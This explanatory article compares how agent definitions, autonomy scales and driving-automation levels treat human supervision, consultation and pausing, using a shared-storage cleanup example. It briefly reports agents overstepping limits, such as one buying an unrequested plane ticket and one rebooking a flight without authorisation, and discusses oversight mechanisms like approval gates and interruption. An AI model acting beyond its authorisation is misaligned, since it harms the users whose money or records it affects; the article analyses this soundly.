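# How definitions and autonomy scales for AI agents treat supervision and consultation

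## What supervision, consultation and pausing mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions in an environment, usually through software tools. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to file a traveller's receipts reads photographs of them, works out the amounts, fills in the company's expense form and submits it. Most current agents run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers chatbots.

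Supervision means that a person watches, approves or corrects what the agent does. Consultation means that the agent asks a person for information, a preference or a decision, and uses the answer. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published definitions of agents, and some have published numbered scales that rank agents by autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without human involvement. An agent that pauses partway through a job to ask someone a question is hard to rank on any such scale, because it depends on a person at that moment, yet pausing may be the most competent step it takes.

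### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model takes the user's request, adds instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory, or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. The cycle can run hundreds of times. It ends when the model returns a message instead of another tool call, and control returns to the user.

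That closing message often reports a finished job, but Bolin notes that it may also be a follow-up question. The loop ends the same way in both cases, so an agent of this kind needs no extra mechanism to stop and ask. The model only has to write a question instead of another tool call.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, puts the cycle into symbols. In simplified form, the agent at step $t$ takes an observation $o_t$ from its environment and retrieves relevant memory $m_t$. The model, written $M$, proposes an action $p_t$, and a set of checks $C$ examines the proposal before anything happens:

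$$p_t = M(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = C(p_t)$$

Only the validated action $a_t$ runs, and it changes the environment and the memory for the next round. The notation helps to distinguish kinds of human contact. A rule that blocks a deletion until a person consents belongs to the second expression, because it applies to an action the model has already proposed. A decision to ask belongs to the first, because Xu lists asking for clarification among the standard actions a designer can give an agent, along with searching and executing. A person who presses a stop button acts on the loop from outside and appears in neither expression.

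### Developer, deployer and user

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails. Different people control different parts. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names the main parties. The developer trains the model and so broadly sets what it can do and how it behaves. The deployer builds and runs the product around it, including writing standing instructions, connecting tools and providing an interface. The user, whom some papers call the "principal", starts the agent and gives it its task. These roles can overlap. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI developed the model and shares the role of deployer with an app maker, and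 the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

Shavit and colleagues also give a case in which the division matters. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases made without explicit approval, and the user could have kept purchasing authority to themselves. The airline could also have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues don't list having the agent ask whether the user really wants a flight before it pays, although the paper discusses clarifying questions elsewhere, separately from approval and interruption.

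### A folder without an owner

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear old files from the company's shared storage. The agent lists the folders, checks when each was last changed, looks up its owner in the staff directory and deletes what is stale. After sixty folders, it reaches one that nobody has changed for seven years. The owner's account number matches no one in the directory. The folder may be rubbish or may hold the only copy of something the auditors will want.

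One possibility is that the software blocks every deletion until the manager clicks a button. A rule that blocks an action until a person consents is called an approval gate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deleting files among the irreversible actions that always warrant approval. But this gate responds to any deletion, so it also applied to the sixty earlier folders, and it would apply here whether or not the agent had detected the missing owner. The manager may see only a folder name and click again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

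Alternatively, the manager is following the agent's log, sees the folder's name and interrupts the run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Interruption requires someone who is watching, knows enough to see the problem and acts quickly enough. It can also leave work half done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone stops after it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that would notify the two invitees.

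In the third course, there is no gate and nobody is watching. The directory lookup finds no owner for the folder, so instead of deleting it, the model asks whether to delete it, keep it or move it to the archive. This is a self-initiated pause, meaning that the agent itself decides to stop, whether to ask, to report or because it should not go on. The missing owner is a blocker, a gap or obstacle that the agent cannot properly resolve without outside information or permission. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* already described agents as pausing for human feedback either at checkpoints or when they meet blockers. Somebody can set a checkpoint in advance, but the agent has to recognise a blocker when it reaches one.

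An agent has to judge when to consult its user. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent can probably find out who last edited the files from the storage system's records, so asking the manager would waste the manager's time. But it would need to ask the manager whether the company still wants the files.

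A pause and a consultation often come together, but either can occur alone. The agent could stop and only report what it found, or it could send its question and carry on with other folders until the answer arrives. Consultation also requires the agent to act on the answer. If the manager replies that the folder belongs to the finance team and that finance records must stay, the agent has to leave it alone and treat the next finance folder the same way.

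Finally, the agent may just delete the folder and move on. If the contents were rubbish, this was the fastest run of the four.

Real products don't fit these distinctions exactly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "escalation triggers", which let an agent run freely until a risk signal appears and then halt it for human input. When the signal is an irreversible operation, the trigger is an approval gate. When the signal is the agent's confidence falling below a threshold, engineers have chosen the threshold, but whether the agent stops at the right time depends on how accurate the confidence estimate is. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's request for human input goes first to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates several agents. The orchestrator determines whether to pass the request to a person, so even a request made at the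 right moment may not reach anyone.

### What a count of contacts records

Anyone who wants a single number for an agent's independence will be tempted to count how often people got involved. Xu's "human intervention rate" is a count of this kind. It measures how often a supervisor has to step in through manual approval, rollback or another correction. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, list it among their safety metrics in two forms:

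$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_i H_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h_i$ marks whether a person stepped in during task $i$, $H_i$ is the number of interventions and $T_i$ is the number of steps. Xu's wording covers the gate and the interruption. It fits an agent's own question less neatly, so whoever runs the count has to decide whether to include it. The intervention rate in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a robotics metric, removes that choice because its definition gives stopping and requesting help as examples of the same event.

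For the ownerless folder, a plain count of human contacts comes out as follows.

| What happens | Who or what starts the contact | What the stop depends on | Contacts at this folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The software, under a rule someone set | The type of action | 1 |
| Interruption | The user | The user's attention | 1 |
| Self-initiated pause with a question | The agent | The agent's judgement | 1 |
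| Deletion | Nobody | Nothing stops it | 0 |

If a low count means more autonomy, or more safety, the run that destroyed the folder scores best. The three runs with a contact tie, although changing the model would affect them very differently. With a weaker model that deletes whatever is old, the gate would still fire and the manager would still press the key, but the agent would no longer ask its question. Counting interventions per step would separate the gate run from the other two because of its sixty earlier prompts, but that difference reflects the number of clicks and is unrelated to the missing owner.

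Measuring how long an agent works, instead of counting its contacts with people, has the same problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops, whether it stopped because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls the measure an imperfect proxy for autonomy and counts questions and interruptions separately.

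The software usually has the information needed to distinguish a permission request from a clarifying question. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent's request for permission to use a tool and its clarifying questions both trigger the same function in the deployer's program, which pauses the agent until an answer comes back. The tool's name shows which of the two occurred, so a deployer who logs only that the function ran can't tell them apart from the log.

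Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, a set of tests for people and agents working together, argue that a single category of "human input" hides distinct roles. They separate clarification of the task, feedback on results and control over actions, and note that either side can start each one. They also score the quality of clarification separately from the amount of intervention. In one example, an agent had to rebook a passenger onto the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without authorisation. With some back-and-forth, it chose the right cabin and obtained consent first. Giving the human a larger part also produced a correct booking, but took 50% more turns. Ranking the runs only by number of contacts would put the failed run at one end of the scale and the best run somewhere in the middle.

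### Three questions for every framework

Three questions recover what the count loses, and they apply to any definition, scale or guideline for agents.

In the shared-storage example, the software, the user or the agent can start the contact. If a framework refers only to "human involvement", the reader cannot tell whether an agent at a given level waits for people or contacts them.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) distinguishes research that treats asking as a capability of the agent itself from interrupt points in the software around it. Swapping the model, as above, is a fair test of which one is at work. The two still depend on each other, since good judgement about when to ask is of little use without a channel for asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a deployer restricts an agent's tools and leaves out the one for asking questions, the agent cannot use that tool to ask the user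 for clarification.

*Does consulting or pausing well raise the system's rating, lower it or leave it unchanged?* One agent might ask the manager about only the ownerless folder, another about all sixty-one folders, and a third about none. A framework that treats contact with a person only as a lower degree of autonomy must rate the third agent highest. A framework that lists consulting or pausing well among the capabilities an agent must have can rate the first agent highest. A framework can also rate an agent only on the tasks it completes, in which case asking the manager affects the rating only if it changes the result.

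The answers matter in practice because definitions influence what companies build. Anthropic trains its models on deliberately ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming, while trying to avoid an agent that stops at every possible question. If each contact with a person lowers an agent's place on an autonomy scale, a developer who wants a high place has a reason to train the agent to assume rather than pause. There is already pressure in that direction. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system.

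Definitions also affect testing. Lassiter and Bent point out that researchers apply the word "agent" to systems with quite different abilities, which makes results hard to compare. The word confuses users too, and the survey cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent. Testers also lack a rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents surface their uncertainty, according to Anthropic.

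The law and official guidance also set requirements for oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as people monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary. A deployer could largely meet that description with a log and a stop button, even if the agent never asked anyone anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build mechanisms through which agents must pause and request human input. An approval gate might satisfy that wording as easily as a well-judged question. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues against starting from oversight because it relies on a human exactly where the human is the weakest link. It argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then summons a person.

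## Definitions that list the properties of an agent

Many definitions of an agent are lists of properties. A system counts as an agent if it has all of them, or as more of an agent the more strongly it has them. This section compares the lists on who starts contact between the system and a person, whether asking a person is an ability of the agent or a feature of the software around it, and whether asking well changes how the system rates. Few lists address these points directly, so the answers often depend on how one reads a phrase such as "human intervention".

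### Textbook definitions from the 1990s

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which counts anything as an agent if one can regard it as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as limbs or motors, to act on them. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig's definition treats the user as just another part of the environment.

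Russell and Norvig also define a rational agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote the version in the 2021 edition. For each possible sequence of percepts, or inputs from the environment, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given the evidence and its built-in knowledge. A question to the user can be such an action. For the ownerless folder in the company's shared storage, let $p$ be the probability that the company still needs it, $L$ the loss from deleting a needed folder, $g$ the gain from clearing out an unneeded one and $c$ the cost of the manager's time. If the manager always answers correctly, the expected scores are

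$$\text{delete} = (1-p)g - pL, \qquad \text{ask} = (1-p)g - c, \qquad \text{leave} = 0$$

Asking is better than deleting when $pL$ is greater than $c$, and better than leaving the folder alone when $(1-p)g$ is greater than $c$. With $g = 2$, $L = 500$ and $c = 1$, an agent that estimates $p$ at 0.1 should ask, and one that estimates it at 0.001 should delete. A rational agent might therefore ask about the ownerless folder and about none of the sixty before it. But if the designer's performance measure counts only folders cleared, deleting always scores best.

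Under the textbook's definition, unlike most later ones, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. The manager's answer is a percept, so an agent that asks the manager loses no autonomy by this standard. It may even have more autonomy than an agent that follows its designer's rule that any folder older than five years can be deleted.

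Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program doesn't, because it runs once and its output normally has no effect on its later input. Communication with other agents, "perhaps including people", is optional and defines a subclass. They write that a software agent "typically runs until it decides not to", so the agent decides when to stop, but they don't discuss an agent stopping to ask a person for input.

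Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, list four properties of an agent: autonomy, reactivity (it responds in time to changes), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards its goals) and social ability. Social ability means that the agent interacts with other agents "(and possibly humans)" through an agent-communication language, a formal language in which programs exchange messages. An agent must therefore communicate, but it can meet this requirement by communicating only with other programs. Autonomy means operating without the direct intervention of humans or others, and having some control over one's own actions and internal state. An agent that asks a question and then chooses its next step still has that control, so asking doesn't obviously make it less autonomous.

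The article opens with an imagined digital assistant that behaves this way. It contacts its user when it sees an email accepting the user's conference paper, looks into travel without being asked, and presents the cheapest and most convenient options for the user to choose from.

Three years later, in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) mentioned humans without the brackets. They wrote that agents should be able to interact "when appropriate" with other artificial agents and humans, both to complete their own problem solving and to help others, and they considered this ability essential to being an agent. This comes close to naming consultation as a capability, since the agent makes contact to further its own task and has to do so at a suitable moment.

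Under definitions that list an agent's properties, contact with people isn't enough to make a program an agent. The expert system MYCIN doesn't count as one because it got all its information through a user who acted as a go-between, so it had no environment of its own to sense or change. The Unix program xbiff, which displays an icon to alert its user when email arrives, doesn't count either, because it can't act flexibly to meet its objectives.

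Lenny Foner, whose work Franklin and Graesser summarise, proposed an even stricter definition. He required an agent to hold a dialogue with its user, be trustworthy and degrade gracefully when their communication goes wrong. None of the later definitions below requires dialogue with the user.

### Four characteristics of increasing agency

Chan and colleagues don't define agency as something that a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

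- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it, without a concrete specification of how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening, that is, without a human in the loop.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
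- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. A user with a search engine types queries, opens papers, follows up bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and then looks through related work on the internet without the user's intervention.

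In this scheme, human involvement matters mainly because it lowers the directness of an agent's impact. Chan and colleagues also place most of what others call autonomy under directness of impact. An approval gate, an interruption and a question from the agent all put a human in the loop, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. One could argue that they do so to different degrees, because a gate blocks the deletion of a folder until a person approves it, while an agent that asks a question deletes the folder on its own once it has the answer.

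Whether an agent that asks about a vague goal satisfies the underspecification criterion depends on what it asks. Suppose a user requests a literature review on school meals. If the agent asks which databases to search, it is requesting instructions that a more agentic system would not need. If it asks whether the user is interested in nutrition or cost, it is asking what the goal is. The definition does not cover that question, because it concerns only gaps in how to reach a goal.

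The definition also leaves open whether to count only the specification an agent had at the start or everything it had received by the end. If only the starting specification counts, an agent that succeeded after asking a question worked from a vague instruction, but if everything counts, it needed more specification than an agent that guessed. The paper's example favours counting everything, which is the stricter option, since the user of the more agentic review system would neither need nor be able to specify which papers were relevant. An agent that asks about the aim arguably meets the criterion, while one that asks for a method does not, and neither gets credit for choosing a good question.

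Goal-directedness and long-term planning neither require nor rule out consultation. An agent can include a question as a step in its plan and base later decisions on the answer, but it can plan just as far ahead without asking anything.

Chan and colleagues set out to anticipate harms from increasingly agentic systems, so a low rating is not a criticism, and someone who shares their concern may welcome a human in the loop. However, they observe strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems. A developer who responds to those incentives could treat the same four characteristics as targets.

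In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used these characteristics to choose 67 systems for a public database. They left out any system without a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), instead requires autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Its minimum for autonomy, based on a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is a system that performs most tasks independently but still relies on its principal's input "for critical determinations". An agent that consults its user on important decisions therefore meets this minimum, as does one that never consults anyone. Vague instructions now fall under generality, which requires an agent to "handle under-specified instructions". Asking the user about them could count as handling them, which is harder to argue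 from the 2023 wording. The index also documents how people control each agent, and its summary of those entries lists approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops, all of which work from outside the agent.

### OpenAI's definition and its clarifying questions

In December 2023, Shavit and colleagues defined agenticness, the degree to which a system has the properties of an agent, as how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four components, each with an example:

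- Goal complexity concerns how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than a classifier that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system can succeed, such as those that involve several domains, stakeholders or external tools, or a long period of time. A system that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
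- Adaptability concerns how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service representatives have more of it than automated rule-based systems because they can deal with unprecedented requests.
- Independent execution concerns how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car with level 3 automation, which can drive without human intervention in certain circumstances, has more of it than a traditional car.

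A system that needs people less is more agentic by the last component. But the paper also lists better "user preference solicitation" among the ways agenticness can make a system more useful. A personal assistant that asks clarifying questions in natural language, "at strategically appropriate times", may serve its users better than an app with many complex settings. The paper therefore treats asking good questions as a benefit of agenticness, although none of the four components includes it and the last seems to count against it.

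An app's user has to work through the settings, whereas an assistant can limit its questions to what matters for the task, so its user may be less involved overall. Such an assistant is more independent than the app but less independent than one that guesses the user's preferences correctly. The definition also allows for some human involvement, since it refers to limited supervision, and Shavit and colleagues expect agents often to cooperate with human "teammates".

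One could also argue that answering a question isn't intervention or supervision at all. Another example in the same list supports this reading. In it, a radiology tool completes certain patient-care tasks without human supervision, including asking patients basic follow-up questions. But the patients supply information and don't direct the tool, whereas a user who states what they want done is closer to supervising. The paper doesn't settle where supervision begins.

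Of the other components, adaptability is the most compatible with asking questions. A folder with no owner is an unexpected circumstance, and asking the manager about it is one good way to react. The customer-service example also fits, since a human representative who receives an unprecedented request may well ask the customer what they mean or check with a supervisor.

Goal complexity is a less obvious possibility. Shavit and colleagues allow a goal to include target levels of reliability, speed and safety. Clearing the storage without losing any record that someone needs is harder than just clearing it, and an agent may be able to avoid such losses only by asking. If the target is speed, asking makes the goal harder to reach.

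In both cases the rating depends on the result. An agent that traced the owner through the storage system's records would rate as high on adaptability as one that asked the manager, and higher on independent execution. That seems right when the records contain the answer. When only the manager knows it, an agent that asks should rate above one that guesses, but under this definition it is certain to do so only if the guess turns out badly. The paper also gives no weights for the four components, so readers can't calculate whether a well-timed question raises or lowers agenticness overall.

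### Five dimensions and the metrics under them

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, draws on both of these definitions. At a minimum, a system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the environment's state. Bent rates systems that do as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (consistent operation over time with the help of memory).

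Autonomy here means the ability to operate without constant external guidance, with an emphasis on handling errors. The example at the threshold level is a trading system that halts trades or lowers its limits when it detects anomalies in market data. At the intermediate level, an inspection drone reroutes around obstacles and changes its procedure when its main sensors fail. At the advanced level, a factory control system devises a new response to an unprecedented combination of equipment failures.

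Of the three examples, only the lowest-ranked, the trading system, involves stopping. It follows a predetermined fallback, so it may rank low because the rule is fixed rather than because it halts. Still, neither the drone nor the factory system reaches a point where it should stop and get help, and a reader could easily conclude that a more autonomous system always finds a way to carry on. Bent also rates a typical personal assistant as intermediate in autonomy, but notes that it still requires user confirmation for significant decisions. The rating is the same whether the software forces the assistant to ask or the assistant recognises which decisions are significant.

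Lassiter and Bent keep the five dimensions in their 2026 compendium and collect published metrics under each. Clarifying questions appear in several places, mostly outside autonomy. For example, under generality, which is part of learning and adaptation, the compendium cites work by Morris and colleagues on artificial general intelligence. That work includes knowing when to seek clarification from a human among the abilities that generality requires. This is the clearest statement in any recent property list that asking is a capability.

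Chiappetta and Mahari have a scale of volition, or proactive behaviour, which the compendium places under goal-directed behaviour. A system scores 0 if it acts only when prompted, 1 if it fills small gaps, 2 if it starts simple subplans or clarifications by itself, 3 if it launches multi-step plans independently, and 4 if it sustains self-directed activity across contexts. A system that asks for clarification unprompted therefore earns some credit, but less than one that goes ahead with a long plan. The scale measures initiative, not whether the question was necessary or the plan was good.

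The same dimension also includes a metric that can count against asking. Multi-step task resilience (MTR) measures how often an agent recovers "autonomously and successfully" from initial errors or ambiguities:

$$\text{MTR} = \frac{\text{tasks with successful self-recovery}}{\text{all multi-step tasks}} \times 100$$

Suppose that 20 tasks each contain an ambiguity. One agent resolves 12 of them alone, asks the user about the other eight, and gets all 20 right. If recovery with the user's help doesn't count as autonomous, this agent scores 12. Another agent that guesses every time and gets 15 right scores 15, despite its five wrong results.

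Another metric, the collaboration quality index, averages ratings of the interaction between agent and human for qualities such as clear communication and responsiveness, so a good question could raise it. Under autonomy, the compendium lists the human intervention rate, and a question may or may not count as an intervention. If it does, the same question to a manager can improve an agent's score on one metric and worsen it on the other. Lassiter and Bent gathered these metrics from different researchers and provide no overall score that would resolve the conflict.

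### A review of 21 works and two company definitions

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, looked for the attributes that scholars commonly ascribe to agentic AI. They narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed works from 2020 to 2025, including those by Bent and by Chan and colleagues. From these they identified eight attributes: adaptability, autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction, learning capability, workflow optimisation, multi-agent systems and temporal coherence.

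None of the eight properties is about consulting a user. Autonomy, which the review attributes to 15 of the works, means carrying out a task with little or no human intervention. The property closest to Wooldridge and Jennings's social ability is "multi-agent systems", which the review attributes to nine works. It covers dialogue and coordination with other agents and systems, but not with humans, whom Wooldridge and Jennings had mentioned in brackets. The choice of works may partly explain this omission, because Raji and Bashir excluded research on conversational AI, which would presumably give more attention to dialogue with users.

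The review also cites Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy as a common foundation for this literature. But that account concerns how much an agent relies on its designer's prior knowledge, while the review's own definition concerns human intervention. Asking its manager about the ownerless folder makes an agent less autonomous under the review's definition but not under Russell and Norvig's.

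Raji and Bashir describe a separate line of legal scholarship that starts from the relation between a principal and an agent. In law, the agent acts within the authority the principal has given it, expressly or by implication, and owes the principal loyalty. Kolt, one of the reviewed authors, notes that the scope of an AI agent's authority can be hard to determine. Asking the principal would be an obvious remedy, but the eight attributes don't include it.

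Companies use shorter definitions. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition mentions the user only as the person who benefits from the work. It doesn't refer to contact of any kind, and it is unclear whether an agent that asks the user a question still acts "independently".

Anthropic's definition, from *Building effective agents* (December 2024), describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. A model that chooses to ask a question is directing its own process, whereas a checkpoint that the deployer imposes takes away some of that control. Most of the longer lists don't make this distinction. A model that never asked questions, or asked them badly, would still meet Anthropic's definition. Anthropic says elsewhere in the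 article that agents may pause at blockers, but doesn't include this in the definition.

The table applies the three questions to the main definitions.

| Definition | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? | What does asking well do to the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Not stated | Yes, but contact with humans is optional | Nothing |
| Jennings and colleagues | The agent, "when appropriate" | Yes | Helps the system to qualify as an agent |
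| Chan and colleagues | Not distinguished | Not distinguished | Lowers directness of impact |
| Shavit and colleagues | The agent, but only in the list of benefits | Yes, in the same list | May raise adaptability and lower independent execution |
| Bent | Not distinguished | Not distinguished | Lowers autonomy if the agent needs the answer |
| Lassiter and Bent | The agent or a supervisor, depending on the metric | Yes, under generality and volition | Raises some metrics and may lower others |
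| Raji and Bashir | Not stated | Not listed | Lowers autonomy if an answer counts as intervention |
| OpenAI, one line | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, one line | Not stated | Yes, if the model chooses to ask | Nothing |

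## Engineering models in which a machine hands back control

Engineers ranked machines by their independence decades before language-model agents existed. They worked on undersea robots, aircraft and cars, where control passes between a person and a machine mid-task and a badly timed handover can kill someone. Some of their models therefore specify when a machine must report, ask or stop, which most definitions of an AI agent leave out. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces graded autonomy levels back to this work, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the autonomy scale for cars to AI agents.

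### Ten levels for undersea robots

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates remotely with a computer's help. They set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision, at a time when many people thought of a system as either automated or not.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
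|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to determine the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Helps to determine the options and suggests one | Need not follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | May or may not carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | Can stop it |
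| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know | Hears what the computer decides to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Hears what the computer decides to report |

At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval before it acts, and at level 6 it relies on the person to interrupt. From level 7 upwards, the person learns about an action only afterwards. At levels 9 and 10 the computer judges whether the person needs to know, so it does decide whether to make contact, but only to report what it has already done. Apart from the request for approval at level 5, no level has the computer ask what the person wants before it acts. A level 9 agent that reached the ownerless folder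 in the company's shared storage would delete it and then decide whether to mention it.

The scale also has no single level for an agent that chooses when to involve someone. An agent that deletes sixty folders, reports the deletions and asks permission to delete one more works at level 7 for the sixty and at level 5 for the last. The level does not depend on how good the computer's judgement is. A level 9 computer that reports only trivia ranks the same as one that reports exactly what its operator needs.

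In the 1978 wording of Level 10, the computer does the job only if it decides that the job should be done, so a computer that held back for good reason would still be at the top of the scale. Later versions lost this ability to hold back. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) shortened the description to a computer that decides everything and acts autonomously, "ignoring the human". A reader who knows only the shorter version would conclude that the most automated machine has no contact with people.

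Parasuraman and colleagues' main proposal was to give a system a separate level of automation for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. When the storage agent asks about the ownerless folder, only its level for selecting a decision falls, because it still handles the other three stages alone. A single scale would rate the whole agent as less automated.

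They also advised designers to be more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the handling of information, especially where a wrong decision could do serious harm. They allowed the level of automation to vary with circumstances during operation, which they called adaptive automation. In their model, involving a person at a stage still means less automation at that stage, but that can be the better design.

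### Asking and stopping in driving automation

The engineering society SAE International ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for a revision dated September, keeps that range. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and notice when something goes wrong. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, but at levels 3 and 4 it works only in the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorway traffic jams.

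A level 3 system has to detect when it is about to leave those conditions, or when it has failed, and issue a "request to intervene" in time for a person, called the fallback-ready user, to respond. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces the standard's definition of this user as someone qualified and able to drive, who is receptive to these requests and to evident failures in the vehicle. In an example from SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a system that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle and asks the user to take over. The user then drives around the crash, so the car doesn't need to park.

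When a level 3 car may need to stop, the person decides whether it should. Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* lists determining "whether and how to achieve a minimal risk condition" among the fallback-ready user's duties. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

At level 4, the system must reach this condition by itself. The 2016 edition gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. A level 4 system may still prompt someone on board to take over, but it can't depend on them doing so.

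Some level 3 systems can also pull over without help when the road has a clear shoulder. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, which quotes the standard, that doesn't make them level 4, because they can't stop safely on their own in every situation that demands it, as level 4 requires.

The step from level 2 to level 3 likewise counts the ability to ask for help toward a higher level. To reach level 3, a system must be able to detect when it is reaching its limits and warn a person in time. Without that ability, it needs a driver who watches constantly, so it stays at level 2. Shavit and colleagues used a level 3 car as their example of independent execution, though its independence rests partly on its ability to ask for help. Above level 3, asking for help no longer counts toward a higher level, because the system must manage when nobody replies.

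A request to intervene also works only if the person can still drive well. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes a paradox in which drivers let automation handle minor hazards, get less practice and become worse at handling the serious ones it hands to them. If their skills fade faster than the technology improves, more automation can make driving less safe. Kaber notes that the same problem arose in aviation when airliners gained computerised cockpits. A rating based on the assumption that a capable person will take over doesn't test whether that is true.

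The idea of a safe stop is imprecise. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the minimal risk condition ambiguous, and SAE International's standard allows it to range from stopping in the lane to leaving the road. For software, a safe stop depends even more on the task. The storage agent can leave the ownerless folder alone and list it in a final report, but an agent that has sent two of five invitations has no equally harmless place to stop. An agent also can't learn what its user wants by stopping. A driving system can assume that its passengers want to avoid a crash, but the storage agent may not know whether the manager wants the folder.

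### When asking is better than acting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated that uncertainty as a problem of choosing between actions. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that examined each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

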